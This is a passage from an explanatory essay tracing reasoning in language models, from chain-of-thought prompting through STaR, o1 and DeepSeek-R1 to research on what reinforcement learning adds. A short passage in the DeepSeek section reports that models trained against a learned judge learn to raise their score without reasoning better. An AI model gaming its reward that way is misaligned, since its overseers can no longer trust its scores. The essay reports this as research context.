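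Most of their experiments used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Besides GSM8K they used MultiArith, an easier collection of word problems that take several steps:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples without steps | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
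| Eight examples with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |
| Eight examples with steps, plus the sentence | 92.8% | 51.5% |

The sentence did much better than eight examples without steps, and on GSM8K it scored most of the way to eight examples with steps. It contains no arithmetic, so it can't have taught the model any. This strongly supports Reynolds and McDonell's view that the model already had the skill and the prompt only had to bring it out. Worked examples still improve the score, perhaps by showing the model which kind of steps to write. When Kojima and colleagues used worked examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense, the MultiArith score was only 27.0 percent, far lower than with the sentence alone.

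They also compared 16 openings on MultiArith, among them the sentence that Reynolds and McDonell had left unmeasured. A selection:

| Opening words | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
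| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

The 2021 sentence would have quadrupled the score. "Let's think step by step" scored higher, but some of its lead comes from the group having picked it as the best of 16 prompts on the same test, and the single word "First" did nearly as well. Sentences unrelated to reasoning left the score unchanged or lowered it, so the gain doesn't come from adding just any words.

A few of the other gains look bigger than they are. On the coin task, the score rose from 12.8 to 91.4 percent. Guessing would be right half the time, so a model that scores 12.8 percent must usually be failing to give a readable answer. When the researchers used a different phrase to ask for the answer, the score rose from 53.8 to 87.8 percent, a gain that is still large but more believable. The new phrase hardly affected the gains on MultiArith and GSM8K.

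The sentence didn't help on commonsense questions. In one case the model reasoned that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that the room is likely to be in a house, so it answered "house". The answer key had "child's room", though nothing in the model's reasoning was false. In other cases the model reached the right answer but kept reasoning and abandoned it, or only rephrased the question.

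The sentence also worked on PaLM, raising its accuracy on GSM8K from 12.5 to 43.0 percent. Having PaLM write many chains and taking the most common final answer raised accuracy to 70.1 percent. This method uses no verifier or worked examples, yet it scored 15 points higher than OpenAI's trained system, which had appeared seven months earlier.

One objection is that OpenAI may have trained text-davinci-002 on worked solutions, so that the sentence was only bringing out a skill the company had deliberately trained. Kojima and colleagues concede that nobody outside OpenAI could inspect all the data. But they also found large gains with the original GPT-3, which had no such extra training. This indirectly supports the players of 2020, who had been using a relative of that model.

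### Observation, test or famous paper

So 2020 to 2022 offers at least three dates, and each has a problem.

If an origin is the first observation, the best date is July 2020. There is good evidence that people saw the effect then, but much less that they were the first, and none that anyone at Google learned of it from them. Wei and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell, but only for the point that results vary with the choice of examples. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in May 2020. If the technique needs a model of about that size, players found it within two months of the first model that could do it. This suggests that the lack of a large enough model, rather than the lack of the idea, had delayed the discovery.

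Nye and colleagues compared prompts with and without a scratchpad in November 2021, before the January 2022 paper from Wei's group that is usually credited as the first controlled test. Wei's group added reasoning steps in ordinary language, a wide range of problems and the three variations that rule out other explanations. These additions probably made the idea seem well supported to anyone deciding in early 2022 whether to build on it.

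Wei's paper on chain-of-thought prompting was clearly the first to be widely read. By December 2022, the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) described many variants of the method, including one that compared chains written in a problem's own language with chains written in English. The survey discusses scratchpads alongside these variants and cites the 2022 version of the scratchpad paper, so scratchpads appear as a relative of chain-of-thought prompting even though they came out two months earlier. A good name can make earlier work look like an offshoot in this way, which is one reason not to date the origin of reasoning in language models by the most famous paper.

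All three dates share the limitation that prompting has only three of the five parts of trained reasoning: variable computation, steps in words and a general pretrained model. Researchers used right answers only to grade the model, and nothing it wrote changed its weights. Lara Translate's summary leaves out this lack of training when it relays the view that companies now sell the same trick as "reasoning" and that the difference isn't structural.

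But prompting did remove an obstacle to that training. Untrained networks hardly ever produced a chain worth rewarding, whereas PaLM, given eight examples, wrote chains that led to the right answer for more than half of the GSM8K problems. Zelikman and colleagues began using such chains as training data within a few months.

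## 2022 to 2025: training models on their own reasoning

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), had a model write chains of thought, kept those that ended in right answers and fine-tuned the model on them. The paper appeared in March, two months after Wei's paper on chain-of-thought prompting. The group, at Stanford and Google, wanted a cheaper source of rationales than human writers and higher accuracy than prompting gave, since a prompted model usually did worse than one fine-tuned on answers alone.

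### Keep the chains that work

The method needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten questions with worked rationales. It then runs in rounds:

1. Prompt the current model with the ten examples and let it write a rationale and an answer for every question.
2. Keep each rationale that leads to the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and let the model try again. Keep the new rationale if it ends in that answer.
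4. Delete the hints from the record, as if the model had found these rationales unaided.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept, and start the next round with the result.

Without hints, the model stops solving new questions after some rounds, because it trains only on those it already gets right and receives no signal from the others. A hint gives it the correct answer, so it can work backward to a reason. In one example prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, the answer marked correct is "grocery cart", and the reason given is that, of the options, a cart makes the most sense for holding groceries.

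Every training step in this loop is ordinary imitation, but Zelikman and colleagues show that it approximates reinforcement learning. Let x_i be a problem, y_i its right answer, and r_i and ŷ_i the rationale and answer that the model writes. The number of problems the model can expect to get right is

J = Σ_i E[1(ŷ_i = y_i)]

where 1(…) equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The change in the weights that raises J fastest is

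∇J = Σ_i E[1(ŷ_i = y_i) · ∇ log p(r_i, ŷ_i | x_i)]

Training should therefore make every chain that ended in a right answer more likely and ignore the rest, as filtering and fine-tuning do. This is a policy gradient method, a type of method that Graves had avoided as too noisy. STaR reduces the noise by taking the model's most likely chain instead of drawing one at random, but this means it explores fewer chains.

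### Higher scores, short chains

The group tested GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test, and Rajani's explanations had not improved results on its five-option version.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with bare answers | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Prompt with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on bare answers | 60.0% | 5.8% |
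| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0 percent scored by a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and fine-tuned on bare answers. On sums of up to five digits, written out in the scratchpad format, STaR reached 89.5 percent after 16 rounds, while a model trained on bare answers reached 76.3 percent. A single round with the hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1 percent to 32 percent.

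The filter is weakest on questions that are easy to get right by luck. Guessing answers a fifth of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, and matching words by similarity answers nearly a third, so bad rationales get into the training data. Some of the model's rationales only restated the question, saying that the answer must have a certain property, that one option has it, and that this option is therefore the answer. Sampling chains more randomly made matters worse, because more of them reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

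The chains also stayed short. On GSM8K, the model used the same number of calculation steps as the human solution a little over half the time, and when the numbers differed, the model usually used fewer. It solved one seven-step problem in a single step by ignoring redundant information. So in 2022, training on right answers did not make the model write longer chains. The ten human examples may be part of the reason, since the group found that keeping them in the prompt stopped the model's rationales from drifting away from the examples' style.

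### All five parts in one paper

Even so, STaR has every part of trained reasoning. Its model, GPT-J, had general pretraining and wrote its steps in words, with more steps for longer problems. STaR used known answers to select which chains to keep, then updated the model's weights by training on them. Liang's 2016 loop worked in much the same way, but it produced database commands instead of words, and its network had no general pretraining.

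The closest rival to STaR comes from OpenAI. In February 2022 Polu and colleagues, building on a 2020 system by Polu and Ilya Sutskever, repeatedly trained a language model on proofs it had found itself and a proof checker had accepted. The steps were in Lean, a formal language for proofs, so the work has four of the five parts but lacks the one about words. According to Zelikman and colleagues, it also required a model already fine-tuned on mathematics and a separate network to estimate how promising a proof was. A reader who thinks formal proofs count as reasoning in text could reasonably prefer this line of work to STaR.

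STaR arguably did not learn from answers alone, because people wrote its ten examples and its hints gave answers away. The hints mattered little on GSM8K, where they supplied chains for only 0.5 percent of the training problems. The examples mattered more, but there were only ten, compared with AQuA's 100,000. March 2022 therefore qualifies as a start date in its own right, based on STaR's resemblance to later training methods. Its mathematics result was unimpressive, since its GSM8K score of 10.7 percent was a fifth of what OpenAI's verifiers had reached on the same problems in 2021.

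### Right answers or right steps?

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) soon found out how much of that was due to the model's small size. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, they ran the loop without hints on a model with 70 billion parameters, which got 23.5 percent of GSM8K problems wrong, against 89.3 percent for GPT-J.

This overstates the effect of the loop. The larger model answered each problem by a vote among 96 solutions, and with the same vote its error rate was already down to 41.5 percent before this training. With a single answer per problem, the training lowered its error rate from 54.3 to 36.4 percent, a large gain but smaller than the gain from starting with a better model.

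The group's main interest was in what to reward. Outcome feedback depends only on the final answer. Process feedback covers each step, either through human solutions to imitate or through human judgments of the model's own steps. Besides wrong answers, the group measured how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step:

| Training | Wrong answers | Faulty step despite right answer |
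|---|---|---|
| Final answers only, with a vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions, with a vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with a verifier | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Training on final answers alone produced almost as many correct answers as training on full human solutions, though final answers provide at most four tokens of information per question instead of hundreds. The reasoning was worse, however. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every 2 days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly found that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled 6 to get the correct answer, 12. The figures for faulty steps are rough because raters disagreed so often that the 19.8 percent could be anything from 8 to 32 percent.

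Uesato and colleagues trained a verifier only on whether final answers were right, but its verdicts agreed with human judgments of the steps 85 percent of the time and with its own training labels only 77 percent. They suspect that a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can check an answer by working it out internally. If so, training on final answers alone can teach a model something about which steps are correct.

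OpenAI ran the comparison at a much larger scale. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had workers label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems, whereas DeepMind had fewer than 10,000 labels. A verifier trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is right, then multiplies the estimates to score the solution. One doubtful step is therefore enough to give the whole solution a low score. For example, a solution with four steps rated 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.2 scores 0.18.

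This verifier solved 78.2 percent of 500 test problems by choosing among many solutions written by a version of GPT-4. On about 230 questions from new science and math exams, with 100 solutions to each, it solved 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for a verifier trained on outcomes and 61.3 percent for a simple vote. Lightman and colleagues attribute the conflict with DeepMind's result to the amount of labeling. In their smaller experiments, a little step feedback worked about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and step feedback worked better when both were given on the same number of solutions.

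All this concerned verifiers. The group deliberately did not try to improve the model that wrote the solutions, and called training it with reinforcement learning a natural next step. They did fine-tune it, but only to teach it to write one step per line. They had the model write solutions, kept those with right answers, and fine-tuned it on them, which is a single round of STaR's loop. They also cite STaR, so the people at OpenAI who worked on mathematical reasoning knew of it by May 2023.

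### Q* and Strawberry

For the next sixteen months the public record consists largely of leaks. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days. Several researchers had written to the board beforehand about a discovery they said could threaten humanity, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Reuters could not see the letter. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI acknowledged a project called Q* in an email to staff after Reuters asked about it. The system could reportedly do well on basic mathematical tests, and some employees thought it might be a breakthrough.

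Nobody involved has publicly confirmed that Q* became o1. Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg on the day of o1's release that its internal name was Strawberry. Three of its builders, Noam Brown, Hunter Lightman and Ilge Akkaya, discussed that name in an interview with Sequoia Capital. Lightman said somebody in the room had been eating strawberries when the project needed a code name. When the interviewer joked that this was more relatable than Q*, Brown changed the subject. The subject matter and timing of the two projects are consistent with a link. If they are the same project, a version of the method was working inside OpenAI at least ten months before the public could use it.

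The builders don't give a start date either. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* only that the company had worked on reasoning for years. Lightman had been at OpenAI for about two and a half years and had spent most of that time trying to make models better at math. If he was speaking soon after o1's release, his work on the problem began in early 2022, around the time of STaR. But he describes a series of special-purpose systems before o1, so o1's method probably came later than the start of that work.

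A particular training run convinced him. The new model beat all the special-purpose systems on math tests. When it got stuck, it would write in its chain of thought that something was wrong and that it should take a step back, which the team called backtracking. The models of 2021 could not do this, and Lightman had doubted that a system that only predicts the next token ever would. Brown recalls that the team had long discussed how to build in such behavior. It appeared by itself when they tried letting the model think for longer as a baseline.

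### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) accompanied the release of o1-preview on 12 September. It attributes the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, through which o1 learned to correct mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach. It doesn't disclose the algorithm, the model's size, the training problems or whether the reward depended on answers, steps or both. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users. Its reasons included competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the chains without first training them to look acceptable.

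Two charts support the main technical claim. One plots o1's accuracy on a math exam against the computation used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the computation used to think about each question. Accuracy rises steadily in both, but computation is on a logarithmic scale, so further gains required multiplying it rather than adding a fixed amount. Cobbe and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that more computation per question could improve accuracy, at least up to a point. The training chart was the newer finding because it suggested that models could keep improving by practicing on problems, without a larger network or more human text.

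The exam is the AIME, a qualifying round for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPQA Diamond consists of science questions for people with doctorates. Codeforces hosts programming contests and rates competitors as in chess. GPT-4o was OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, vote among 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
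| GPQA Diamond, one answer | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

The model available that day was o1-preview, which was clearly weaker than the one that made headlines. Human judges preferred it to GPT-4o for math, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

The announcement shows that OpenAI was still using the idea behind the 2021 verifiers three years later. When o1 generated 1,000 solutions to each AIME problem and a "learned scoring function" ranked them, the score rose to 93 percent. At a programming olympiad, OpenAI used such a function together with test cases to choose which programs to submit. The system scored 213 points, while random submissions would have averaged 156. In both cases, the verifier was an addition to a model that already reasoned well. Whether a verifier was also used to train o1 remains unknown.

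Outsiders traced o1 to a different origin. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract puzzles, described it as the full realization of "let's think step by step", because OpenAI applied the idea in training as well as in use. This fairly describes what changed between 2022 and 2024, but ARC Prize based it on the same announcement that everyone else had read.

### Eight answers to one question

DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1*. The paper says o1 was the first to get better results by lengthening the chain of thought, and that no public method had matched it. It lists work by Uesato and colleagues and by Lightman and colleagues on rewarding individual reasoning steps among the earlier attempts.

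DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. It started with its base model, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, and gave it a short template asking for reasoning and then an answer. A program compared each math answer with the known result, or ran the model's code against tests. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* gives the reward as 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. A second, smaller rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning in the marked place.

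The update rule is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and DeepSeek's researchers had introduced it in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer i with reward r_i gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the others:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If six had been right, each right answer would have an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A rare success on a hard problem therefore has a large effect on training, as does a rare failure on an easy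 one. When all eight answers are right or all are wrong, their rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from the question.

The size of each change also has a limit. Let ρ_i be the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximizes the average over the group of

min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i)

minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The clip function keeps ρ_i between the two bounds. If ε is 0.2, a right answer from the example contributes 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08 once it has become 1.2 times as likely, and making it 1.5 times as likely adds nothing. This stops a few lucky answers from changing the model drastically in one step.

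Older methods trained a second network, usually as large as the first, to estimate how well each answer was going. The 2021 verifier did much the same by predicting success after every token. GRPO replaces that network with the group's average, which saves a great deal of memory and computation. STaR needed no second network either, but it would have trained only on the two right answers and discarded the other six. GRPO also learns from the wrong answers, but it penalizes every token in a wrong answer equally, so neither method locates the mistake.

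### Chains that grew by themselves

Over thousands of training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. With a vote among 64 answers, it reached 86.7 percent, slightly above o1's 83.3. The exam has only 30 problems across its two sittings, so that 3.4-point gap is about one problem. A Nature Asia press summary gives R1-Zero's score as 77.9 percent in the version of the paper that Nature published in September 2025.

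R1-Zero's average response grew steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek gave no reward for length. In one example, a partly trained version is well into an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the first line. DeepSeek's researchers called this an "aha moment". It closely resembles the backtracking that Lightman described. Together, the two accounts are good evidence that reinforcement learning tends to produce this behavior when the model is strong enough.

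The strength of the base model matters. Zelikman and colleagues could not get their loop started with GPT-2, even on addition, because it solved too few problems to learn from. DeepSeek gave a base model with 32 billion parameters more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it reached only 47.0 percent on the AIME. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same model on about 800,000 samples prepared with the help of R1, it scored 72.6 percent. So the smaller model could learn to reason well from examples, but had trouble learning through trial and error. A better base model was therefore probably the most important thing STaR lacked in 2022, ahead of any change to the algorithm. Harder practice problems may have mattered too, since a model doesn't need a thousand tokens to solve a grade-school problem in four steps.

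R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed languages within a single chain. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek added several stages:

1. Fine-tune the base model on a few thousand long, readable chains of thought.
2. Train it with reinforcement learning, adding a reward for staying in one language. This slightly lowered accuracy.
3. Let the result write several solutions per problem, keep about 600,000 correct ones, add 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and fine-tune the base model again from the start.
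4. Run reinforcement learning once more, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

The third stage of R1's training matches STaR's loop in almost every detail, including the return to the original base model. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, and the December version of o1 scored 79.2 percent.

DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps but gave up. In general reasoning, a single step is hard to define and harder to judge automatically, and human labels are too expensive at this scale. Worse, a model trained against a learned judge learns to raise its score without reasoning better. Lightman's verifiers only ranked finished solutions, so the models that wrote those solutions could not learn to exploit the verifiers' flaws. *VeriGate* (2026) still lists such exploitation as a reason not to use step scores as the main reward. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement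 Learning* (2026) describes a method that rewards a verifier only for judging final outcomes correctly but also improves its ability to check steps, which is close to what DeepMind had noticed in 2022.

Gibney (2025) reports in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that by September 2025, other researchers were already applying R1's methods to existing models and trying to extend them beyond math and code.

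### Go and poker

Brown did research on poker before joining OpenAI, and his account of o1 starts with games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, spent about 30 seconds on each move. Brown told Sequoia Capital that people underrated how much this time mattered, because the program was noticeably worse than the best humans when it had to move instantly. It used the time for Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. That works in Go but not in poker, which needed different search methods. Brown joined OpenAI wondering how to let language models benefit from extra time too, using a method that would work for any subject.

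A researcher from game-playing can be expected to trace o1 partly to games, and Lightman, who came to o1 through language models and math, gives a different account. But written evidence also supports the connection. In 2017 Anthony and colleagues published expert iteration, in which a fast network, the apprentice, learns to imitate a slow expert that improves on the network's moves by searching. The better apprentice then makes a better expert, and the cycle repeats. Zelikman and colleagues name this as an inspiration for STaR, which replaces the expert with a check against the right answer. Uesato and colleagues call their own training expert iteration and also cite DeepMind's later work on Go.

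DeepSeek tried an AlphaGo-style tree search for R1, with a second network to judge unfinished solutions, but without success. The possible continuations of a text multiply far faster than those of a Go game. When DeepSeek capped the number of branches, the model got stuck on mediocre solutions, and the judging network was very hard to train. Reasoning models did keep the game-playing programs' practice of learning from their own wins and losses.

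Of the five parts, the Go programs have three: variable computation, a checkable result and training on their own play. They lack steps in words and a general pretrained model. AlphaGo did have a narrow equivalent of pretraining, because it began by learning from human games, and Brown thinks this got it started. Researchers came to see that stage as an impurity, and its successor AlphaZero did better without it. He says the emphasis on learning from scratch led much of the field to overlook what a network could gain from huge amounts of human text. Then GPT-3 succeeded by learning almost entirely from such text, and many people lost interest in reinforcement learning. If he is right, part of the delay between AlphaGo and o1 arose because researchers focused on either reinforcement learning or pretraining and undervalued the other.

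## Whether training adds reasoning or brings out what pretraining gave

Brown's complaint that researchers undervalued either pretraining or reinforcement learning raises the question of how much each contributes to a reasoning model. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out skills the base model already has, a view known as elicitation, then having the idea sooner would not have produced o1 much sooner. In that case, some of the years before 2024 were a wait for better base models, and one could argue that reasoning originates in pretraining. If reinforcement learning creates new skills, works such as STaR have a better claim to being the origin.

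### One attempt or 256

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It measures pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first on 10 percent of its attempts and the second on 2 percent. The trained model solves the first on 80 percent of its attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 40 percent and the base model 6 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

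Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math collection, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the model became more reliable on the training problems, with accuracy rising from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but it solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each (pass@256).

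With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the GSM8K problems that the models solved least often. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had written at least one sound chain. Luck is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar check on 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but the problems were not far beyond its ability, since almost a quarter of its individual attempts succeeded.

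These results are good evidence that much of the gain comes from reliability. The gain still matters, because a model that is right once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt was right. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether training at a larger scale would overtake the base model. They did extend a model's range with one method, fine-tuning on chains written by R1.

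### Better answers without training

If training only makes likely solutions more likely, sampling differently from the base model should do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each whole solution to the fourth power and rescaling, so that a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

A common setting called low temperature sharpens the probabilities of each token separately, which can give a different result from sharpening those of whole solutions. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with a probability of 40 percent, and another leads to two solutions with probabilities of 30 percent each. Sharpening token by token chooses the second opening 84 percent of the time, because it is more likely overall. Sharpening whole solutions chooses the first opening 61 percent of the time, because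 it leads to the most likely single solution.

Nobody can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate this with a procedure that never uses the correct answer. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The procedure keeps one of the two versions, using a rule that compares their probabilities. After ten such rewrites, the model adds the next block.

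These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. MATH500 is a set of competition problems and HumanEval a set of programming tasks. The reinforcement learning used only math problems:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Sharpening whole solutions | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 78.5% | 53.7% |

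The low-temperature row is perhaps the most informative, because lowering the temperature, an ordinary setting, captured two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500. The new method captured 87 percent but generated about nine times as many tokens. Karan and Du's larger wins on another model, Phi-3.5-mini, mean less because reinforcement learning had hardly improved that model's math and had made its programming worse.

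*Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version of the method that runs 7 to 40 times as fast and does at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. But the method may not work on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Karan and Du's original version on the AIME exam and found no consistent gain for either of two base models. With the smaller model, the share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent.

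### A thousand examples, thirteen numbers

Another way to find out what training adds is to see how little is enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with chains of thought written by Google's Gemini. This took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME before the fine-tuning and 15 after it. It solved 17 when the researchers added the word "Wait" to stop it from finishing early.

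Only about 54 percent of the 1,000 chains ended in a right answer, so the model was probably learning a way of working more than new mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suppose that the model had already seen much reasoning in pretraining and that fine-tuning just activated the ability. However, the examples came from a reasoning model and were specially selected. Training on a random thousand from the same pool brought the score to only 11 problems. The experiment shows that a model can copy this way of working from just 1,000 examples once another model has it.

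In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 new ones, which shift the existing weights along fixed directions. Reinforcement learning, which needed no written reasoning to copy, raised the model's GSM8K score from 76 to 91 percent. Training the same 13 parameters to imitate written solutions raised it only to 83 percent.

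Thirteen such numbers take up 26 bytes, enough for about 26 letters of text. They can't hold much arithmetic, so nearly all the skill must come from the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. The size of the GSM8K gain is less certain, because elsewhere the paper lists the model's score before this training as 88.2 percent, a figure taken from other researchers. Across six math tests of varying difficulty, training only the 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the gain from training every parameter.

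Zhang and colleagues traced most of the gain from reinforcement learning to a small share of tokens. The training had raised their smaller model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, recovered 90 percent of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35 percent by itself.

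A further test complicates this apparently strong support for elicitation. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's most likely token at the same kind of position, instead of the trained model's, accuracy reached only 14.7 percent. So the trained model did more than select the base model's most likely tokens more consistently. It chose different tokens at a few important points, and the base model could usually continue from there.

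Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the source of backtracking inside a network. They ran one of Meta's base Llama models on chains of thought written by a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. They recorded the base model's internal activity shortly before each point where the text backtracks, and subtracted its average activity. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activity as it generated text made that model backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's activity did not.

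Llama therefore already had an internal signal related to backtracking, and fine-tuning connected it to the behavior. Ward and colleagues studied only one model, and the signal also appears where no backtracking follows, so they found at most part of the mechanism. It is also easier to recognize that a text is about to change course than to know when to change course.

### Solutions the base model does not reach

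The best evidence that training can build something new comes from a model trained on an artificial language. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce a long string to a single target letter, rewarding it only for reaching the target. Because they wrote all the rules and pretraining text, they could check every step and knew what the model had seen.

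Solving the harder problems by applying one rule at a time takes more than the 256 tokens the model may write. The pretrained model solved 17.5 percent of the test problems within 1,024 attempts and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

The model learned shortcuts by combining rules. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts did not appear in pretraining, and the model reused them on later problems. In a second experiment, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned valid shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits, which it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training.

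Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on successful attempts only, which is essentially STaR's loop. It improved faster at first and then stalled. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that did no harm, and a model trained to imitate the attempt learns that step too. GRPO, which also learns from failed attempts, discourages steps that are common in them. This suggests that the change of algorithm after 2022 may have mattered more than STaR and R1 alone would indicate.

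The result is somewhat narrower than it sounds, since the hard problems were hard mainly because the known method didn't fit within the token limit. But Abdulsalam and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, one on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) and one on combining skills, that also report solutions the base model didn't find with extensive sampling. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the early gain to better formatting, but 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent even under lenient scoring.

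The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a solution needs five steps and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in 100,000 attempts, which is too rare to show up in any practical test. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90 percent, the model will solve the hard problem 59 percent of the time. The base model could already do each step occasionally, but it almost never did all five in one attempt. Whether the improvement counts as a new ability is mostly a question of definition. The important point for dating is that training can only start if the base model gets the individual steps right often enough.

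### Which base models respond

Small replications support the same conclusion. In January 2025 Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley released TinyZero, which applied the R1-Zero recipe to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A Qwen base model with 3 billion parameters learned to try combinations and check them, for less than $30 of computing. A version with half a billion parameters did not learn to reason. So the training can be cheap, at least for a narrow game, but the base model has to be good enough. Other cheap replications are weaker evidence about base models. *Tina* (2025), for example, starts from a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's chains of thought.

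The model family matters as well as size. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. One possible reason they mention is that Qwen's pretraining may have included problems like those in the tests.

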